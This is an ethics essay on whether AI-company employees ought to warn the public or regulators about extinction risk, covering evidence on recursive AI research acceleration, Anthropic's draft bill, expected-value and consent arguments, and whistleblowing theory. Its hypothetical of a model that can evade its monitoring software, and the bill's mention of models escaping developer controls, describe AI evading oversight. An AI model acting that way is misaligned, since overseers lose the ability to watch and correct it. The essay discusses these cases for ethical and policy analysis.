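The main dispute is over whether AI progress would be recursive, with each improvement leading to a faster one. Nearly everyone Field interviewed accepted that AI can help with AI research, but 16 of the 25 expressed doubt at some point that progress would be recursive.

Suppose that developing a new generation of models takes 12 months, and that AI then doubles the speed of research once. Each later generation takes six months. If every generation doubles the speed again, the intervals shrink to 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and all the generations together never take more than 24 months, however many there are. Physical limits would stop this eventually, but perhaps not before AI had far surpassed people. If each generation also takes twice as much work as the one before, because researchers have already used the easy ideas, the two effects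 cancel and every generation takes 12 months.

METR's finding is evidence against exact cancellation at Anthropic over the past year. It isn't yet enough to tell a single jump from the start of a runaway process, because both would look the same at first.

The length of tasks that AI can complete is the most popular evidence for continued acceleration. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. According to Field, the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every six months since 2019, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it now doubles every four to four and a half months. A system that can do a day's work would reach a month's work in about 26 months if the length doubled every six months, and in about 17 if it doubled every four.

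Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it's unclear how long a task AI would have to complete before coding counted as automated, or whether any finite length would be enough. It's also hard to test AI on long tasks, because someone has to assemble many problems that take people several days.

Companies' records of their own work avoid some of these problems. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on figures that OpenAI published in November, reports that the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents finish on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in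 May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

### Reasons to doubt a runaway process

Doing some tasks much faster may not speed up the whole project much. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.8 times. This is one reason to distrust the more dramatic claims. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.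 In April, Anthropic took seriously the possibility of a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be as well off with no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which it considers very unlikely.

METR's own estimate is uncertain too. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. The tests use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at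 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that the details could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

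Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, though it had become less confident of this. This can be reconciled with METR's factor of two, which compares Anthropic with its own past and includes causes other than AI. The part due to AI is about 1.7. However, METR thought that the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By November, as an earlier section described, Anthropic counted its threshold for doubled research speed as met, with future models in mind.

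The best evidence for doubt comes from OpenAI. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of a similar index. The research group Epoch AI puts the general rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, not double. The overlap between the two periods probably hides some of the acceleration, but it is unlikely to account for most of the difference. OpenAI's researchers also credit people with nearly all the main ideas behind its recent models, though some developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent.

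Choosing ideas may be the hardest part of research to automate, because no one can check in advance which directions will prove fruitful. Mother Jones mentions an Anthropic mathematician's claim that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Even if the proof is correct, it would only partly resolve the doubt about whether AI can choose ideas, because people had already chosen the problem and anyone competent can check the solution.

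It seems well established that AI speeds up AI research, but the evidence that this effect compounds comes largely from one company's data over about a year. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. A sensible person could think that research automation in 2027 is quite possible without making it their default expectation.

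### Imminent harms and urgent action

A harm is imminent if it will happen soon, and action is urgent if waiting would make it fail. The two often coincide, but not always. If an infection takes ten years to kill someone but is treatable only in the first month, treatment is urgent even though death is not imminent. A disaster that will happen tomorrow and can't be stopped is imminent, but no action to prevent it is urgent.

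A warning has to come early enough for the remedy to be in place before the danger arrives. Suppose that dangerous AI systems will arrive in four years, and that a law to control them takes three years to pass and enforce. A warning meant to produce that law would have to come within the first year. If an employee waited eighteen months for the danger to become more obvious, the evidence would be better, but the law would take effect six months after the systems arrived.

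If the systems will arrive in two years, a new law would come a year too late even if an employee gave her warning today. Her warning would have to reach someone who can act faster. Quicker measures exist, since in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If a similar measure took six months to arrange, a warning given within the next eighteen months could still help.

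With twenty years to go, she has seventeen years to prompt the same law. It might then make sense to gather better evidence first, and what she knows about today's models will be out of date long before the deadline anyway.

She won't know which of these cases she is in. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to two years, 40% to four years and 30% to twenty. If she warns people now, there is a 70% chance that a law could arrive in time, because both the four-year and twenty-year cases leave long enough to pass one. If she waits two years, only the twenty-year case would leave enough time, so the chance falls to 30%. She would have to learn something very valuable by waiting to make up for this. A premature warning can also do harm, because people may ignore the next one.

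Faster AI progress brings the danger closer, leaving legislators less time to respond. Field found concern in 17 of his 25 interviews about a widening gap between AI's abilities and institutions' capacity to respond. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, largely to give society more time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look*.

Irreversible harm is another reason to act early. When a product breaks, a company can recall it and pay compensation, so a late warning still does some good. Nobody can compensate the victims of extinction. It may also be too late to act well before anyone gets hurt. Lifland and colleagues worry that China could steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and no recall would be possible after such a theft. An employee should therefore judge how much time is left by when the harm will become impossible to prevent, which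 may be long before the first deaths.

### The test in Anthropic's draft bill

Some legal tests depend on imminence. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had drafted a federal bill and shown it to US lawmakers. According to CNA's summary, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

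In the four-year example, a warning in the first year describes a danger still three years away, so it would probably fail this test at the only time when it could lead to a new law. The test also works poorly for recursive self-improvement. A model that speeds up AI research may pose no direct danger but still help produce a dangerous successor a year later. By the time the risk from the successor is imminent, its developer may already have built it.

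The restriction still has a good reason behind it, because the power to shut down a company's product is open to abuse. A government that could use it based on a disputed forecast might stop almost anything. A court order also works much faster than a new law. If a judge can halt a model within days, it may be reasonable to wait until the danger is close, as long as halting the model still works by then. Much would depend on how judges read the phrase, since a model could pose a real risk today of a disaster that happens later.

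Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives. A test for when the state may stop a company doesn't determine when a person should speak, because a warning stops nothing by itself and the people who receive it can ask for more evidence before they act.

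## Whether an uncertain risk of extinction creates a duty

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. That belief alone doesn't oblige her to do anything. The first section gave a rough principle that people with a real chance of reducing a serious risk to others ought to do so if they can without unreasonable sacrifice. To apply it, she needs a way to handle a probability that nobody can check. She might estimate how many lives a warning would save on average. She might object that her company is endangering people who never agreed to it. Or she might argue that such a large danger calls for caution even without proof.

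### Counting expected lives

The expected number of deaths from an event is the number it would kill multiplied by its probability. A 10% risk to 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths. If the employee's disclosure cut the risk by one millionth of its size, from 10% to 9.99999%, it would save 800 lives on average. It's hard to argue that the harm of losing a job outweighs 800 lives. Gowers makes a similar calculation for mathematicians, who would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

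The estimate of 800 lives is easier to dispute because it multiplies an accurate population figure by one millionth, which is a guess. An equally sensible person could have chosen one thousandth, which gives 800,000 lives, or one billionth, which gives less than one.

Disclosure could also increase the risk, because rivals might speed up or the company might respond to a leak by telling its safety staff less. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a disclosure cuts the risk by one millionth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected saving falls from 800 lives to 160. At even odds it is zero, and if the chances are reversed, the disclosure causes 160 more deaths on average. An employee who can't tell which outcome is more likely can't derive a duty from this calculation, however many lives are at stake.

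Counting only expected lives also puts no limit on what the employee may do to save them. If saving 800 expected lives obliges her to give up her job, it would seem to justify exaggerating a test result too, provided that regulators would take the exaggerated result more seriously than the true one. Anyone who finds that repugnant thinks that something besides the number of expected lives matters.

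The expected toll of an extinction risk grows much larger if it includes people who don't exist yet. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected toll is 8,000 people alive today, or 10 billion if it includes the 10 million billion people who, on one of Bostrom's estimates, could live on Earth in future. Häggström takes the 8,000 very seriously but won't say it is enough on its own to forbid the release. He considers bringing in future generations an impractical detour when AI may kill people alive now.

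### Pascal's mugging

Häggström hesitates because multiplying tiny probabilities by vast outcomes can lead to absurd conclusions. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks a man called Pascal for his wallet anyway, claiming to have magical powers and promising extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep such a promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the offer is worth 100 on average, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

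*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic, in which the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the fate of humanity. This version is much closer to the employee's situation.

A 10% risk of extinction is far larger than the chance that the mugger in Pascal's mugging will keep his promise. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* calls it a normal probability, of the sort people reason about constantly, and reports that people who work in AI safety give figures such as 10% or 50%, never one in a sextillion. Nobody would accuse people of falling for a trick if they left a building that had a 10% chance of collapsing. Governments and companies can affect a large part of a 10% extinction risk, so Pascal's mugging does not justify ignoring it.

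One employee may affect very little of the risk. If her disclosure removes one millionth of a 10% risk, the chance that it prevents extinction is one in 10 million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that Pascal's mugging is not a concern at probabilities of one in a million or above, because people routinely guard against risks that small. Pilots train for engine failures, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally as a result. The employee's chance of preventing extinction is a tenth of the one-in-a-million threshold, so the paper's suggestion does not cover it.

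The threshold is deliberately conservative, though, and the essay adds that the result depends on how one divides up an action. Crossing a road once without looking is unlikely to injure anyone, but doing so habitually is dangerous. If a thousand employees each made a disclosure that removed a millionth of the risk, together they would remove a thousandth and have one chance in 10,000 of preventing extinction. This holds only if each disclosure reduces the risk further, which the thousandth disclosure of the same test result would not do.

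A comment on the essay proposes that tiny probabilities are suspicious when they lack evidence, not because of their size. Voters can roughly calculate their chance of casting the deciding vote, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from long observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the known failure rate of a familiar component with experts' estimates for a new type. The employee's one-in-a-million probability has less support than any of these. She would do better to ask whether a particular regulator could use the specific information she has. If so, she has a reason to disclose it that doesn't depend on the figure of 800 lives.

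### Imposing a risk without consent

Häggström imagines a taxi carrying a passenger and two close relatives towards a bridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the jump with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's decision to release a new model. A model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill billions of people rather than four, and nobody knows how likely that is. Altman has also asked hardly any of the people he may be putting at risk, whereas the driver asks his passengers first.

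Häggström thinks the differences make Altman's obligation to hold back even greater than the driver's. The size of the benefits doesn't explain why Altman should be the one to decide whether they are worth the risk.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, reaches a similar view in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. A company would have to examine the risks as rigorously as the benefits and submit its case to independent reviewers. The benefits would also have to exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps a factor of 10 rather than 1.1, in case the calculations were wrong. Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence. A safety argument that scientists broadly accept, combined with testing, is near the top. Fixing one dangerous behaviour without understanding its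 cause is much lower, and people's general impression that a system is probably fine is at the bottom.

These principles don't need an exact probability because they put the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. A firm that wants to store explosives under a block of flats has to show that this is safe, and the residents can object without first calculating the chance of an explosion. Uncertainty makes the calculation of expected lives less reliable, but under these principles it counts against the company.

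They still need a rough judgement. Häggström wouldn't object to a release with a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, while Saunders thinks one in 1,000 is probably too much. There is no agreed limit between these figures. The unsolved questions in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) include how to define an acceptable risk and how to make trade-offs when many effects are hard to quantify.

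The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls this limit his Faust parameter. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release separately. If every new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. At a risk of one in 1,000 per model, it would take 693 releases to reach that point.

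The duty not to impose the risk falls mainly on the company and the people who run it. But people can't accept or refuse a danger that someone has hidden from them. A mechanic sitting in the front of the taxi who knows that the brakes are faulty should tell the passengers, even if the driver probably won't listen. An employee who knows of a hidden test result has a similar reason to reveal it. This reason depends less on the third premise of the risk-to-duty argument, because the public has a claim to the information even when it is unlikely to change the outcome. The reason doesn't apply to an employee whose fears rest entirely on published arguments, since she has nothing hidden to reveal.

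### Whether all innovation imposes risk

Carmakers and power companies also endanger people without asking each of them. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder finds it plausible at first that a right not to be harmed includes a right not to be put at risk of harm. But Steigleder points out that an unqualified right of this kind would have absurd consequences, because ordinary actions constantly put others at some risk. If everyone had a veto, one person could stop any large project.

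Häggström accepts this and gives up on individual consent in favor of democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. No existing institution could hold that vote. And a majority can't really consent on behalf of a minority, just as two of the passengers can't agree to the jump for the third.

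An alternative is to require consent only above some probability of harm. *Risk Ethics* objects that nobody has found a credible way to choose the limit, and that any limit would be implausible if it ignored the benefits. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests that risk has a second sense, based on what is normal rather than what is probable. Roughly, a harm is a serious risk in this sense if it could happen without anything very abnormal going wrong. Making toast could burn down the neighbours' flat, but only after an unusual series of failures. People disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would have to be similarly abnormal. Those who think ordinary training often produces the wrong goals will say it wouldn't.

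Many everyday risks also seem fair because the people who bear them benefit from the same system. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also use cars or ambulances, and the law limits speed and requires drivers to carry insurance. An AI company could argue that everyone will likewise benefit from the cures its AI helps find. The comparison holds only if those benefits reach the people at risk and someone outside the company sets the limits, and even then insurance could not compensate anyone for extinction.

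All innovation is risky, so a ban on imposing any risk is untenable. But that doesn't show that a company may decide alone how much risk of extinction everyone else should bear. Some people at the companies agree. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announces that he is about to join one of these companies, but he objects to any private company having the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger.

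### The case for precaution

According to the precautionary principle, when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of proof does not justify delaying protection. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why scientific standards of proof can be wrong for such decisions. Scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to have found something new, which keeps textbooks reliable. But if early evidence suggests that a chemical is poisoning people, it would be indefensible to ignore it until the claim meets the scientific standard of proof.

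Hansson also describes someone who carefully checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. She may reasonably say that she knows it isn't loaded. If somebody then points it at her head and asks to pull the trigger, she may also reasonably refuse, because a mistake could now kill her, even though her evidence hasn't changed.

A good record can be misleading too. In another of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. Five more people get cancer, but nobody can distinguish the increase from chance. Similarly, if each release of a new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 90% chance that ten releases would pass without one.

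Hansson says that scientific judgement should still guide the use of early evidence under the precautionary principle, so the principle doesn't require people to act on every fear. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies the principle to whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence at all, on the grounds that evolution gives little support to the assumption that general intelligence is safe for the species that has it. That reason for alarm is much more speculative than a failed safety test, and a principle that treated both as sufficient reasons to stop would prohibit almost everything.

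### Delayed cures and less careful rivals

Excessive caution can also kill people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

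These limits are so high partly because the model compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. In that case, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He adds that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks that a year of research would cut the risk from 10% to 8% should therefore favour waiting, even if she counts only people alive today. For someone who starts from the superforecasters' 0.38%, even eliminating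 the risk would fall short of that threshold. Because a delay could also lose lives, the appeal to precaution depends on the disputed probabilities it was supposed to avoid.

Häggström replies that Bostrom says nothing about consent and counts only existing people. The patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses the operation for herself, whereas a company would be operating on everyone. An 80-year-old with cancer may want the operation when her granddaughter doesn't. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic says the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The response is that the paper examines one ethical view without endorsing it. On that reading, the paper shows that delay has a serious downside, but not that any company may go ahead.

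The other objection to precaution is that less careful developers will continue if a careful one stops. Carlsmith thinks this is the only viable justification for trying to build a superintelligence at present, since he doesn't believe the benefits alone justify the risk. Saunders wants companies that rely on this argument to find out how close their rivals are, seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, and write down the conditions under which they would stop racing.

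Both objections are stronger against halting AI than against disclosing a danger. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't delay any cures by itself, and a regulator can impose the same rule on every company in its jurisdiction. But an employee can't take information back once it is public, so precaution also gives her a reason to be careful about what she reveals and to whom.

### What to believe when informed people disagree

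Each of these arguments requires at least a rough estimate of the risk, and the surveys show that well-informed people's estimates differ widely. Suppose an employee equally trusts two experts who have read the same research, but one puts the risk of extinction at 20% and the other at 0.1%.

On a conciliatory view of disagreement, someone who learns that an equally informed and capable person disagrees with her should move towards that person's opinion. For example, if two people add up the same bill and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake, and neither has a good reason to assume it was the other. On a steadfast view, someone who has assessed the evidence well may keep her opinion, because a clever person's disagreement does not weaken that evidence.

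People who always become less confident when others disagree may end up without firm views on anything controversial, including whether disagreement should make them less confident, since philosophers dispute that too. Staying confident is also risky, because people who have assessed the evidence badly usually think they have assessed it well.

The employee could combine the two estimates by taking their plain average, which is about 10%, or their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 1.4%. The geometric mean is about 14 times the sceptic's figure and one-fourteenth of the worried expert's. As with the survey results, the plain average makes sense if she thinks one of the two estimates is right and has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she regards both as rough guesses at the same quantity that could be several times too high or too low.

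Very low estimates pull the geometric mean down sharply, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone. If the sceptic had said 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%, while the plain average would stay at about 10%. A single estimate of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said.

Either average, 10% or 1.4%, is well above the one in 1,000 risk that Saunders thinks is probably too much, and the sceptic's own estimate equals it. Even if the employee gave the worried expert only a 1% chance of being right and the sceptic 99%, her estimate would still be about 0.3%. The choice of average matters more for a decision about delay. Removing 0.8 percentage points would cut a 10% risk by less than a tenth, but a 1.4% risk by more than half.

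If the employee has seen an alarming test result that an outside expert hasn't, his lower estimate of the risk is weak evidence that she has misjudged the result. She shouldn't simply average their estimates, but she can't expect him to trust hers either. The best way to resolve the disagreement is to show him the result, if she is allowed to. Agreement among her colleagues can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because people who got their views from the same book haven't judged the risk independently.

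### Fear, pay and colleagues

People who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety. They then work with people who share their fears, and a researcher who decided that the risk was negligible might have to change careers.

Companies often pay staff partly in equity, or shares in the business, which lose value if the company gives up profits for safety. Carlsmith accepted equity in Anthropic even though he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits. He admits that safety decisions could cost shareholders a lot of money, and says he wants the money from his equity for donations but also for his family and his own freedom.

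In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, another Anthropic employee says that equity hardly affects their judgement, and that their social circle and a stable, high-status job influence it more. A commenter replies that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there.

A potential duty can also distort a person's judgement. Gowers wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. An employee who would have to risk a good job if the argument were right has a similar motive to find it unconvincing.

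These pressures push in opposite directions, but they may not be equally strong, so averaging the two groups' opinions may not remove the bias. Some people feel both pressures. For example, a safety researcher who owns shares in her company has an interest in believing that AI is dangerous enough to require her work, but also that it is safe enough for the company to sell.

An employee can ask herself what she would think if her salary depended on the opposite conclusion. If she wrote down her views before she joined, as Carlsmith did, she can also check whether they have changed and whether new evidence explains the change. Outsiders can't examine her thinking this way, so they will learn more from a test result they can check themselves than from her estimate of the risk.

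### What one ought to do given the facts or given the evidence

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Physicists now know that it couldn't, so the danger of ignition was not in fact a reason to cancel the test. It may still have been a reason given the evidence at the time. Saunders believes that the calculations had ruled out the danger beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström is less comfortable, and quotes a 1946 report that described ignition as very unlikely but further work as "highly desirable". Because it was written after the test, the report is imperfect evidence of what the physicists thought beforehand. Either way, they can't be shown to have made a good decision just because the atmosphere didn't ignite.

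Suppose an employee reports a frightening test result that turns out to come from a software bug. Given the facts, she ought to have said nothing, but she may have been right to speak given her evidence. Someone who hid strong evidence of danger also did wrong, even if no disaster followed. A duty meant to guide people's decisions has to depend on their evidence, because they can't act on facts they don't have.

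An employee's best choice given the evidence can even be one that she knows isn't the best given the facts. Suppose she thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. The invented numbers below measure how much good or harm each choice would do.

| Choice | If the danger is real | If it isn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the evidence | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Report it confidentially to a regulator | +80 | −10 | +35 |
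| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An employee ought to publish if she knows the danger is real and say nothing if she knows it isn't. If she doesn't know, she ought to make a confidential report, even though one of the other two choices would certainly turn out better.

An employee's duty must depend on what she could easily find out as well as what she already knows, because otherwise she could avoid the duty by not looking. Gowers put off reading about extinction risk, much as he had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. A safety tester who leaves a colleague's report unopened because she suspects what is in it can't excuse her silence by saying she didn't know.

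## When an employee may disclose and when an employee must

Suppose the safety tester learns from her colleague's report that a new model can evade the software that monitors it. Her managers release the model anyway and publish a reassuring summary that omits the result. Most people would say she may tell someone outside the company, and many would say she must. Now suppose an engineer who trains models has no such document but has concluded from publicly available writing that the work could kill everyone. What he may or must do is much less clear, and the two best-known theories of whistleblowing disagree about his case.

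### Why disclosure needs a justification

Revealing hidden information is not wrong in itself, since scientists do it as part of their work. But an employee who reveals her employer's secrets has a special relationship with the people she exposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists think that employees have a duty of loyalty to their firms. Stronger reasons can outweigh this duty, but it always carries some weight. Others reply that a job is only an exchange of money for labour, which creates no duty of loyalty.

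Even if the sceptics about loyalty are right, an employee who discloses usually breaks a promise of confidentiality. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* suggests that breaking such a promise doesn't necessarily leave a person "morally clean", even for a good cause. Disclosure may also harm her colleagues, most of whom had no part in the decision she objects to. They could lose their jobs, and they may trust each other less afterwards.

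The strength of these objections depends on who receives the disclosure. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, thinks that going to the media raises the most ethical questions. Tyler Shultz instead went to a state regulator after learning in 2015 that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving regulators and investors about its products. His disclosure is unusually easy to defend because the deception was illegal, he had inside evidence, and the regulator had the power to act. An employee who fears extinction from AI may have none of these advantages.

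### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers who are worried about the safety of their company's product. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his wording. An employee is permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

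She is obliged to go public if two further conditions hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a version with less strict conditions. The employee must try only as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety, and disclosure only has to be likely to prevent the harm without imposing an unreasonable burden. Both versions are about informing the public, so a confidential report to a regulator presumably needs less justification.

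### A harm that may never happen

A common example in this literature is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Suppose a fault in a car kills one driver in 100,000, and the company sells a million cars. About ten drivers will die, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000, so it's fair to say that the product will do serious harm. If AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, it isn't fair to say that it will cause extinction, because it probably won't.

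Almost no one who fears extinction, then, meets De George's harm condition as worded. The wording is at fault. If an engineer found that a reactor had a 10% chance of exploding next week, nobody would tell him to keep quiet because it probably wouldn't. The condition should cover a serious risk of great harm. Earlier sections examined whether the risk from AI is serious.

Most AI development is lawful, but that also doesn't matter for this condition. De George asks only about harm, and companies sold asbestos legally for decades. Lawfulness matters later, because a regulator may have no power to stop lawful conduct.

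AI companies are unusual in openly admitting the danger of what they build. Ford did not publicize the Pinto's fire risk, but Anthropic's head of alignment science has publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%. An employee who repeats this estimate tells the public very little. Because of the admission, she no longer has to prove that the fear should be taken seriously, but she still has to show that the company's policy is wrong. Its leaders will reply that a careful company at the frontier is safer than a careless one. Whether that is true depends on what rivals and governments would do, and a safety tester may know no more about that than anyone else.

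The admission is also general. A company can say for years that AI might be catastrophic without mentioning that a particular safeguard failed.

### Internal channels that may be sincere

De George's requirement to raise a concern internally makes sense because colleagues may know that an alarming result came from a software bug, and if it didn't, they can probably fix the problem faster than a journalist can. The requirement seems easy to apply when managers bury a complaint, but it is harder when they investigate for two months and conclude in good faith that the employee is mistaken.

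Her concern is still unresolved, so De George would permit her to go public once the board has also heard it. But sincere disagreement from people who have seen all her evidence should make her less confident, though it should lower her confidence less if they would lose a fortune by agreeing with her.

A more serious difficulty is that an employee may not have time to try every internal channel. If a warning is useful only within the first year, she can't spend eighteen months working her way up to the board. The TU Delft version allows for this. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) similarly expects people who leak state secrets to try lawful routes first unless these would be useless. An employee who suspected that her company's leaders were planning to seize power would hardly need to tell them first. So an employee who skips a slow or hopeless channel may fail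 De George's third condition without doing anything wrong. In most other cases she should meet that condition.

### Convincing an impartial observer

The evidence condition is what distinguishes the tester's case from the engineer's. The tester has a document that an impartial observer could compare with the published summary to see that the company had left something out, without forming any view about superintelligence. The engineer would have to convince the observer that the company's work is too dangerous to continue. Informed experts who have read the same arguments disagree greatly about that, and even Gowers, who is about as close to the required observer as one could hope for, hasn't settled on a position.

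De George also requires evidence that the company's policy is wrong, so it isn't enough for the observer to agree that the risk is too high to ignore, as many would. A person can take a 5% risk very seriously while believing that it would be higher if this company stopped.

Under Saunders's principles, the company should have to convince the observer instead. This is a good reason for a government to demand evidence before a release, but it is less convincing as a rule for when employees must go public. If disputed conclusions were enough to create that duty, a researcher who believed that safety rules were delaying a cure for cancer would also have to publish confidential documents. The engineer's case fails the evidence condition, which counts against a duty to go public. He may still say what he thinks, because that permission never depended on the condition.

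### Whether disclosure would prevent the harm

Neither employee meets De George's last condition if he means it literally. No single disclosure will prevent human extinction, so neither has strong evidence that theirs would. Even the tester can only hope that a regulator orders the company to fix the monitoring.

The condition is too strict for ordinary cases as well. A nurse who knows that her hospital is hiding deadly infections surely ought to call inspectors anonymously, even if she thinks there is only a 30% chance that they will act. Whether she ought to disclose seems to depend on how much good the disclosure can be expected to do compared with the harm to her and others. It makes sense to require a good chance of success when speaking would ruin her, but a much smaller chance is enough for a phone call that does her no harm.

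Weakening the condition supports a duty to disclose more clearly for the tester than for the engineer, because she can name an official who could use her document. The engineer can add his voice to a public debate, but if he can't tell whether that will slow the companies down or make their rivals speed up, its effects don't give him a duty to speak.

### Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory, of which De George's is the model, doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. He describes "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule" and identifies three paradoxes.

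- **Burden.** The standard theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent harm when one can do so at a modest cost. Actual whistleblowers often lose their careers.
- **Missing harm.** Many reveal fraud, lies or falsified records that threaten nobody's life. One could call all of these "harm", but the word would then mean little more than "moral wrong".
- **Failure.** The standard theory demands strong evidence that disclosure will succeed, but whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn of.

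His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After the shuttle exploded and killed its crew, Boisjoly testified to the presidential commission. It was too late to prevent the deaths, but his testimony could still keep the official record from being false.

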